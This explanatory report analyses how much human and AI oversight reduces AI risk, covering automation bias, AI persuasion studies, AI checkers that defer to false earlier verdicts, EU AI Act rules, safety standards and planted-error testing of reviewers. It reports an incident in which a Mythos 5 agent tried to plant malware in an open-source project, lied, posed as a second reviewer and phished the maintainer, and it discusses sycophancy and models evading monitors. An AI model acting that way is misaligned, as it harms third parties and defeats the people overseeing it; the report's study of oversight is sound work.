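*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely too heavily on AI advice. Explanations reduced this overreliance when checking the advice was easy compared with solving the task alone. Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation also reduced it.

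Language models also tend to agree with users' views, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If a user wrongly believes that the folder is temporary and asks the agent to confirm it, the agent may do so. Its answer seems to be a second opinion but only repeats the user's mistake.

An AI system might also talk a reviewer out of a correct objection. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but researchers have measured how persuasive AI can be in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model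 about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

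The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell the difference, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims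 that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

This should worry anyone who expects reviewers to judge an AI system's work by discussing it with the system, although the participants were not reviewers. Nobody had asked them to find errors or given them a source to check, and a policy opinion is not right or wrong in the way that a drug dose is. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, and few companies would give a coding agent that instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that AI could persuade human auditors, but they did not test it, and a shift in political attitudes cannot be converted into a catch rate.

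Expertise may offer some protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about elections but less so about oversight, because a reviewer has to stay persuaded only until she gives her approval.

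### When the person harmed has no control

Under the car standard, engineers can count a pedestrian's reaction as risk reduction. That reaction is largely independent of the driver's, since a phone that distracts the driver does not distract the pedestrian. If the driver avoids half of the possible collisions and the pedestrian avoids half of the rest, together they prevent 75%, which reduces collisions by a factor of 4.

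General-purpose AI could harm many people who have no chance to react. If a stranger turns a woman's photograph into a fake sexual image, she does not see the request and cannot refuse it. She may find out only after others have seen the image.

Other people have some control over the harm because it requires their cooperation. A fraudster, for example, gets nothing until a pensioner sends money. The pensioner's caution is a protection, but the fraudster writes the message to overcome it. An analyst therefore can't use the rate at which people reject clumsy scams to predict how they would respond to one an AI model has tailored to them.

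When other people bear the harm, the user also has less reason to be careful. Swain and Guttmann estimate that checkers do best when their own safety is at stake. If users of AI behave the same way, they will pay the least attention to harm that falls on others. Yan's experiment cannot settle this, because the excessive actions mostly put the user's own money, privacy or files at risk. A company should not assume that users would block as many harmful actions by an agent that ranks job applicants as they did in the experiment.

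### When two checkers miss the same things

Two reviewers can miss the same errors without communicating, because some errors are hard for anyone to catch. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. A tenth of the errors are subtle, and each reviewer misses 82% of those but only 2% of the rest. Both reviewers then miss 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8% of all errors. Together they reduce risk by a factor of about 15, although multiplying their separate factors of 10 would give 100.

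Anthropic's experiment allows the same comparison for a human and a classifier, since both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Its published counts give this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of all commands. If their mistakes were independent of the classifier's, they should also have refused about 13.6% of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about 16. They refused 6, or 5%. Adding the testers therefore only reduced the dangerous commands that got through from 116 to 110, a further factor of 1.05.

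An analyst who knew only the two overall catch rates would have multiplied 9.1 by 1.16 and claimed a combined factor of 10.5. The actual factor was 9.6. The difference is small because the testers caught so few commands. Even if the two checks had been fully independent, about 100 dangerous commands would have remained. With a better human reviewer, the same degree of overlap would make a much larger difference.

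Swain and Guttmann's formulas for dependent checkers predict that the testers would catch about 15 of the 116 commands if dependence were low, 14 if it were moderate, 8 if it were high and none if it were complete. The testers caught 6, which is closest to the prediction for high dependence and suggests that the overlap was strong.

With only six catches, the true catch rate for commands the classifier missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If the two checkers were independent and every command was a separate case, six or fewer catches would occur less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic has not published the commands or said how many different ones it used. If testers saw the same few commands repeatedly, one or two of them could account for most of the overlap in what the two checkers missed.

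The commands may also have differed in how obvious the danger was. A less obvious command would be harder for both the tester and the classifier, making it a common cause of their misses. The size of the overlap between their misses would then depend on how many such commands Anthropic happened to include. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the classifier's misses were not concentrated late in the sessions, when the testers were doing worst.

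The testers judged each command without knowing the classifier's verdict. If a product shows people only the commands a classifier has allowed, they may assume those commands are safe and check them less carefully, which would increase the overlap.

### AI checkers that defer to an earlier verdict

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another's work, sometimes after a tool or a first reviewer has examined it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether the earlier verdict affects the later one. They asked four AI models that could run code, query databases and inspect files to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. They then repeated each judgement with one added sentence falsely claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

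The false sentence led models to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. Access to the evidence did not prevent this. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the model investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then gave the verdict attributed to the expert instead. Both Claude models also reversed themselves more often when they investigated for longer. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work led models to reverse about one correct verdict in ten.

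For the main model in the study, a false note overturned 18% of correct verdicts overall. Suppose a checker working alone catches 90% of faulty outputs, which reduces the number that get through by a factor of 10. If a false approval from an earlier reviewer also overturned 18% of the checker's correct verdicts, the checker would catch only 0.9 × 0.82 = 74% of the faults that the reviewer had wrongly approved, reducing their number by a factor of 3.8.

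Brown and colleagues reduced the 18% to 5% by adding a line that told the model not to defer to earlier verdicts. But when those verdicts were right, they had corrected 30% of the model's own mistakes, and the added line reduced that to 12%. They also wrote the line knowing what kind of false note to expect, so it might work less well against other kinds.

In most of these tests, a false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success. Rejecting good work wastes time, but it is less dangerous than approving bad work. Liu and Gao found the more dangerous pattern in security reviews of code. They gave AI models pairs of C or C++ functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, with notes from an analysis tool. They compared true notes with false ones about the same operations across eleven model configurations and 16,572 reviews.

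A false assurance that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. A false alarm that the check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. The models accepted false assurances much more readily than false alarms, which is a problem for a chain of safeguards because a tool that misses a fault is likely to pass it on with an assurance.

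Telling the models to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help. In one test, having the model verify each note separately before reviewing the code raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain could have been chance. These experiments tested AI reviewers, so they do not measure how often such notes would mislead people. But doctors also made worse diagnoses when ChatGPT gave them flawed recommendations. A company that shows an AI checker's approval to its human reviewers should not assume that they will judge the work independently.

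### A maintainer outside the test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing how well AI agents could hack into a simulated network. It had given the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. Nobody had told it to do this. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent had mistakenly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a system in the test.

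The project was a network-scanning program called myNetwork. Its maintainer, the developer who decides which changes to accept, had no connection with AISI. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the proposed change and warned on the project's page that it contained hidden malware. The agent posted a denial and altered the code to look harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, to claim that she had reviewed the change herself and found nothing wrong. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that the agent planned to space its supporting posts a few minutes apart so that they would look like independent opinions.

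Two people appeared to vouch for the code, but both opinions came from the agent that wrote it. The tactic nearly worked on Demir. In NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters report, he recalls wondering whether he had wrongly accused someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer agreed and rejected the change.

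The maintainer counts as independent because what caused the agent's behaviour did not affect his ability to stop it. He had not set the agent's task and gained nothing if it succeeded. The open internet access and missing filters made the attack possible but did not weaken his control over the project, and the agent could not add the code without his approval. He also had the code itself and a warning from someone who had run it, so he did not have to rely on the agent's account of itself.

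The maintainer's independence had limits. The agent sent him deceptive emails, some with malicious downloads, to try to steal the credentials it needed to accept the change itself. If it had succeeded, his refusal would have had no effect. It is also unclear whether he would have spotted the malware without Demir's warning. Demir's use of Claude introduced a possible common cause of failure, because the same company had developed Claude and the attacking model. Demir also ran the code himself, and that check did not depend on either model.

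AISI could not have counted the maintainer as one of its own safeguards, because it had not arranged for him to review the agent's work or tested how often he would catch malicious code. His one success does not establish that rate. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and it is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

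## What laws, standards and AI developers let human oversight count for

A company may have people review its AI system because the law requires it, even if the reviewers prevent little harm. For any rule on oversight, it matters whether the rule requires oversight, whether it lets oversight lower another requirement, and whether it requires proof that the oversight works. If a rule lets oversight lower another requirement without requiring proof, a company can qualify with oversight that doesn't work.

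Four documents are especially relevant to general-purpose AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security, and developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in safety-related equipment, and UL 4600 is an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles.

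| | Requires human oversight? | Lets it lower another requirement? | Demands proof that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | People must be able to oversee the system effectively, but no catch rate |
| Code of practice, safety chapter | Not of individual outputs | Possibly, through the developer's own risk estimate | For safety measures in general, but no catch rate for people |
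| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Possibly, by changing the AI's usage level | No catch rate |
| UL 4600 | No, it assumes no human driver | Only if the safety argument supports it | Yes, as part of that argument |

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Some uses in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine are high-risk, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Article 14 can apply when an employer uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, but it usually does not apply to a coding agent that deletes its user's files.

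The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

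Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Developers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. The requirements cover most of the steps in the five-part formula for preventing harm:

| Step | What Article 14 requires |
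|---|---|
| Coverage | No minimum share of outputs, except for some biometric identification |
| Noticing | Overseers can monitor the system, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias |
| Judging rightly | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output correctly |
| Acting in time | Overseers can intervene or stop the system, with no time limit stated |
| Action works | Overseers can override or reverse the output, and the system halts in a safe state |

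People must be able to do these things, but there is no minimum for how often they must succeed. For example, a developer must enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system, but awareness may not change what they do. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, 20 hours of AI training did not protect physicians from flawed advice.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes ways regulators could test compliance, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist might have approved the permission prompts in Anthropic's experiment because testers could read each command and refuse it with a click, but the testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

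An experiment would show this, but it takes much more work. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90% of one kind of error, a company has to plant 29 errors, and the reviewer has to catch them all. If the company plants an error in one case out of 20 to keep the task realistic, the reviewer has to go through 580 cases, which takes about 48 hours at five minutes each.

Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", so oversight adds to the Act's rules on matters such as data quality and accuracy. A developer may not weaken other protections on the grounds that a person will check the output. Article 9 also puts safe design ahead of control measures, and both ahead of information and training for users, much as the medical-device rule does.

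The two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people, is stricter. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, which effectively sets coverage at 100%. Suppose each person would accept 10% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same false match 1% of the time, a risk reduction factor of 100. But two officers looking at the same blurred photograph may well make highly dependent judgements. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence gives 5.5%, a factor of 18.

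Police, migration, border and asylum authorities do not have to follow the rule if EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. Police may have good reasons to act quickly, but a false match can lead to an arrest, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

### When a human takes a system outside the rules

Human involvement can matter more in determining whether Article 14 applies to a system than after it applies. Article 6 of the Act exempts some systems from the high-risk rules, including Article 14, if they pose no significant risk. For example, a school might use AI to look for unusual patterns in grades that teachers have already given. The exemption can apply if the system is not meant to replace or influence the teachers' assessments without proper human review.

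This works much like a C0 controllability rating for a car. An early judgement that people will remain in control removes a set of requirements, including those for oversight, and nobody has to measure how well the people do. If the teachers accept every change the software suggests, the school has taken credit for human control that they don't exercise.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, creates a similar incentive because it restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. A company may be able to avoid the restriction by having an employee make the final decision. But in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank employee's signature is not enough if the score in practice decides who gets a loan. The court looked at what the human contributes,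 which a checklist can easily miss, though it did not set a catch rate.

### When losing oversight is the hazard

The code of practice covers a few very capable models and large-scale harms, such as help with building weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a document describing how they manage these risks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

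The code does not generally require people to review a model's outputs. It assigns responsibility for "oversight" within a company to senior managers and board members, who supervise how the company handles risk. They may make good decisions about whether to release a model, but they will not see its individual actions, such as a command that deletes a customer's records.

The code lists the level of human oversight among the factors that can affect a model's risk. A developer could therefore argue that its model is safer because people supervise it closely. The developer would have to justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and its safety measures must hold up against people who try to defeat them. But the code doesn't set a minimum share of problems that supervisors must catch.

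Such an argument is especially weak for loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the code's definition, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An analyst estimating this risk cannot assume that an operator will shut the model down, because the hazard is that the operator no longer can.

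OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses its obligations under EU and Californian rules, covers risks from models that circumvent oversight mechanisms. OpenAI assesses some models it uses only internally for these risks.

### Standards for AI in safety equipment and vehicles

ISO and the IEC published TR 5469 in 2024 to connect AI with functional safety. It sorts uses of AI into levels:

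| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, where it cannot make decisions automatically |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, with the same distinction about automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough that it cannot affect it |

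Engineers then consider how far existing methods can show that the AI has the required properties. The harder this is to show, the more the usage level matters.

Suppose a camera system uses AI to detect workers near a factory press. If it stops the press by itself, it is level A1. If it only advises an operator, who decides whether to stop the press, the factory could argue for A2. But an operator who always follows the advice is in practice leaving the decision to the AI. As in the US military's MIL-STD-882E, the category depends on how the system is arranged, and engineers do not have to measure how often the operator corrects it.

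TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. A follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. If TS 22440 keeps the distinction between A1 and A2, it could close this gap by requiring evidence that operators reject bad advice often enough for the decision to be theirs.

UL 4600, by contrast, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a manufacturer cannot rely on an attentive driver to catch the vehicle's mistakes. The manufacturer has to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument can still rely on other people, such as a technician who cleans the sensors before each trip, but the manufacturer has to give reasons to believe that they will do their jobs. UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to track safety performance indicators, which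 can show after the vehicle enters service that an assumption in the safety case was wrong.

A company could use the same approach for an AI agent. It would first assume that nobody will catch the agent's mistakes, then include a reviewer in its argument only if it had evidence of how many mistakes that reviewer stops. If the reviewer's catch rate later fell, the argument would no longer hold.

Both documents assume that engineers can describe what the equipment is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most risk management standards for AI were developed for narrow systems. Analysts are supposed to state a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, but what a general-purpose model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the other systems it connects to. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways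 people might misuse their models. Without such a list, an analyst cannot say which hazards a reviewer is meant to stop, or test whether the reviewer stops them.

Ziosi and colleagues also warn that emerging safety practices for these models often do not fit established risk management and may even undermine it. Monitoring can easily be a poor fit because it mainly helps a company detect problems and escalate them to the right people. A plant analyst would not count that as a protection layer unless someone or something also stopped the harm in time.

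### What OpenAI expects its staff to do

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set out how staff should respond to alerts about models in training and testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the process. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

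In addition to its 30-minute target for alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the model's activity if it has probably crossed a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

Most human oversight of AI lets the system continue unless someone objects, but this rule pauses it after an alert unless staff dismiss the alert. Staff can therefore reduce the protection that monitoring provides. Suppose the monitors detect 95% of dangerous activity. If every alert led to a pause in time, the risk reduction factor would be 20. If staff wrongly dismissed 10% of the genuine alerts, the process would stop only 85.5% of dangerous activity, and the factor would fall to 6.9.

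The staff are still useful, because without them every false alarm would halt research. But their judgement can only lower the protection an automatic pause would give. A safety analysis of this process should therefore credit the risk reduction to the monitors and the pause, and treat a wrongly dismissed alert as one way they can fail. The analysis also has to allow for delay, because even if everyone meets the time limits, a pause could come an hour after the concern arises, too late to prevent a data leak that takes five minutes.

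OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from 28 September 2026, went further. OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

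In the proposal, people help AI agents check training data, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and an on-call employee receives urgent alerts from a live monitoring system. The monitoring should have high recall, which means that it misses few harmful actions. High recall usually leads to more false alarms, so the employee may see many harmless alerts before a real one.

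IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, to guard against inattention, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. This covers the case where an employee sleeps through the alert, but it may not cover one where they acknowledge it without assessing it, unless acknowledging an alert also requires a decision about it.

Several senior managers would also review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. Three managers who each approved half of all unsafe runs would together reduce risk by a factor of 8 if their mistakes were independent, but only by a factor of 2 if they all relied on the same misleading test result. IT之家 reports that the managers responsible for a run would be accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for handling any incident. That encourages them to be careful, but some also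 have a reason to want the run to go ahead.

The Indian Express reports no required catch rate for the monitors or the staff. It also says the guidelines cover only this type of training, not how employees or customers use the finished model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, covers deployment. OpenAI describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit the consequences or "alert us so we can intervene". Human intervention is therefore part of OpenAI's stated reason for relying less on any single safeguard. But most of the measures it describes are technical, such as training models without live internet access and having its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments.

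OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before outside release. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that such decisions do not always favour release, but this does not show what share of unsafe models they would stop.

### Credit without a stated requirement

Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its own models might sabotage the company's work or other important systems. In a pilot report from October 2025, it judged this risk to be very low but not negligible, largely because of evidence that the models did not have persistent harmful goals and could not easily hide harmful plans. If that is right, reviewers will rarely face sabotage, but this rarity can't be credited to their oversight.

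Anthropic did publish a catch rate for people when it tested permission prompts, but as a reason to rely on them less.

Even a measured catch rate can lower a requirement only if someone has stated the requirement. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria based largely on practice in other hazardous industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The analyst in the tank example could calculate a credit because the plant had set a tolerable accident rate, but an analyst can't do the same for a developer that promises only to keep risk "acceptable".

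Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing thresholds, so that when a measure of danger passes one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. For example, a developer might promise that once a model can complete a realistic cyberattack in tests, the model won't go into use until the developer's monitoring staff can stop at least 90% of planted attempts.

The scores reflect what companies had promised in writing by 2025, which may differ from what they do, and they depend partly on subjective judgement. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve without inventing new practices.

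The law may discourage some precise commitments about oversight, because a company that promises a 90% catch rate is easier to prove wrong than one that promises "appropriate" oversight. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

### Whether oversight rules do more good than harm

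Supporters of oversight rules point to other benefits as well as catch rates. A person can be held responsible for a decision, explain it to those affected, and consider facts that the system never received. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant whose income has just doubled. An employee with the authority to override the model can look at a recent payslip and change the decision.

This is a good reason to have the employee, but it may not reduce overall risk much. If only 10% of wrongly rejected applicants complain, and the employee corrects every one of those cases, the risk reduction factor is 1.1. AI governance practitioners quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also say that oversight is not a catch-all for managing risk, and that it depends on the overseer having enough training, authority and knowledge of AI to recognise a problem.

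Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

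Her argument applies better to some overseers of AI than to others. A lawyer who cites cases invented by AI could have looked them up, so it seems fair to blame the lawyer. It seems much less fair to blame a worker whose employer expects them to decide on hundreds of AI recommendations a day with no practical way to check them. An employer that can blame the worker also has less reason to fix the system.

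The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy would correct a discriminatory AI system (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The professionals made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from either a system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

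An auditor could easily misread this result. Suppose the professionals rejected 20% of the recommendations from each system. An auditor who looked only at the discriminatory system might conclude that the professionals stopped 20% of the unfair recommendations, for a factor of 1.25. But they would have rejected the same share from the fair system, so their rejections would not show that they recognised discrimination. The professionals' own biases also affected their decisions, and in interviews they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

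The task was difficult because discrimination often appears only across many decisions. A reviewer who sees one rejected woman at a time cannot easily tell whether the system would have accepted a similar man. Someone who compares acceptance rates for thousands of applicants is much more likely to find the problem. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to prevent discrimination, but weaker evidence against other kinds of human oversight.

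In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and found that they rely on oversight that, according to the available evidence, people mostly cannot provide. He argues that this makes the policies worse than ineffective, because they give the public a false sense of security about governments' use of flawed or controversial algorithms and shift responsibility from agencies and developers to frontline staff.

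Green would require an agency that wants to adopt an algorithm to justify using one at all and to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case before it could adopt the algorithm.

One objection is that officials who decide without an algorithm do not have to pass such a test, even though they also make mistakes and discriminate. A strict burden of proof could therefore keep out an algorithm that would make fewer mistakes than they do. But an agency with such an algorithm could defend it on the algorithm's own record, without claiming that staff catch the remaining errors.

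## What it would take to earn a credit

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, and airports already collect this kind of evidence about their security staff. Many use threat image projection, a system that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the officer notices them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report that many countries require such systems, which also help identify officers who detect too few threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that officers who spot a projected threat learn at once that it was a test, and that those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. An organisation could test the people who review its AI system in a similar way.

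### Testing one reviewer against one hazard

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to decide 1,000 refunds a day. Ten of them are harmful because the agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account. Software passes 300 of the 1,000 decisions to a human reviewer, who can cancel a refund before the bank pays it. To find out how much she reduces the risk, the shop could take these steps:

1. Name one hazard and one human role.
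2. Fix the reviewer's task, the screen she works from and her workload.
3. Plant known errors among her normal cases.
4. Count how many she stops, and calculate a lower confidence bound.
5. Measure how many harmful refunds reach her, and how often she acts in time.
6. Repeat the test after any substantial change to the model, the screen or the workload.

The shop has to name a single hazard because the result won't apply to others. A reviewer who is good at comparing two account numbers may be bad at spotting a customer who has lied about a broken lamp. The workload matters because attention declines over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study of threat projection data in which officers with a high workload began to detect fewer threats after ten minutes. The drop was 2% at first, and then detection fell faster as the shift went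 on. A test with 50 refunds a day would therefore be weak evidence of how well a reviewer handles 300.

One hospital has shown that errors can be planted in normal work even when the work is sensitive. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports an experiment that added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but the planted cases had invented names and records, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, which gives a catch rate of 70% and a risk reduction factor of 3.3. With only 50 cancers, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 55% and 82%. Each radiologist saw about eight planted cases, far too few to judge anyone individually.

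Including 50 healthy mammograms also revealed that the radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of them. The shop should similarly plant some unusual but correct refunds to see how many its reviewer wrongly cancels.

### What the refund reviewer is worth

The shop plants five wrong-account refunds a day for 40 working days, 200 in all. It plants them before the routing software chooses which refunds to send for review, so the test covers the software as well as the reviewer, and it blocks payment of any that get through. Suppose 120 reach the reviewer, she catches 60, and she cancels 54 of those in time. She has stopped 27% of the planted refunds (60% × 50% × 90%).

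| | Reach the reviewer | Caught | In time | Harm prevented | Harmful refunds paid per day | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 60% | 50% | 90% | 27% | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| After improvements | 95% | 80% | 95% | 72% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Usual credit for a plant operator | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 90% | 1.0 | 10 |

The second row would be a very good result for most reviewers in the AI oversight experiments, but it is still well below 10. Improving only one term does not raise the factor much either. If the reviewer in the first test caught every error she saw, the factor would rise only to 2.2, because 40% of the harmful refunds would still never reach her.

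The shop also has to allow for chance, as carmakers do when they test drivers. If the reviewer stops 54 of 200 planted errors, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence only that she prevents at least 22% of the harm, which is a reduction by a factor of 1.3. To demonstrate a reduction by a factor of 10, she would have to stop at least 188 of the 200.

Plants sometimes estimate an operator's reliability without a test. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a 15-minute method from Dow Chemical for checking whether a failure probability of 0.1 is realistic. The method doesn't extend to claims of 0.01, and it relies on published error rates for similar tasks. The evidence on people who review AI is still too limited to provide those rates. Even for plants, Bridges thinks drills are probably better, because estimating the response to one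 alarm takes about as long as testing it.

The result can go out of date quickly. The shop's test takes about two months, and the developer may replace the model before it ends. The shop could keep planting errors permanently and recalculate the factor from the latest 200, but the planted errors would have to resemble the ones the new model makes. Suppose a reviewer sees ten harmful refunds a day. Six contain obvious errors, of which she stops 90%, and four contain subtle ones, of which she stops 25%. She stops 6.4 of the ten, which reduces harmful refunds by a factor of 2.8. If a new model no longer makes the obvious errors, she stops one of the remaining four, a factor of 1.3. Only 3 harmful refunds a day now get through instead of 3.6, but the shop can no longer claim a factor of 2.8 for its reviewer.

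### When errors are rare

Nine months after the planted cases ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session. They knew it was an experiment, and half of the cases showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic, where about 1% of cases showed cancer. Seven of the 15 cancers that someone had missed earlier were found by all six radiologists. The two settings differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists were, if anything, more motivated in the clinic, where they thought they were examining real patients.

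Laboratory experiments support this. In a simulated baggage search in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people become much more willing to answer that nothing is there, but generally no worse at telling a target from a harmless object. The shift in willingness was large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, perhaps because researchers left some weaker results unpublished.

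The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that they were right to report nothing, which reinforces the habit. Many reviewers of AI output get little feedback, so they may be less affected than people in the laboratory.

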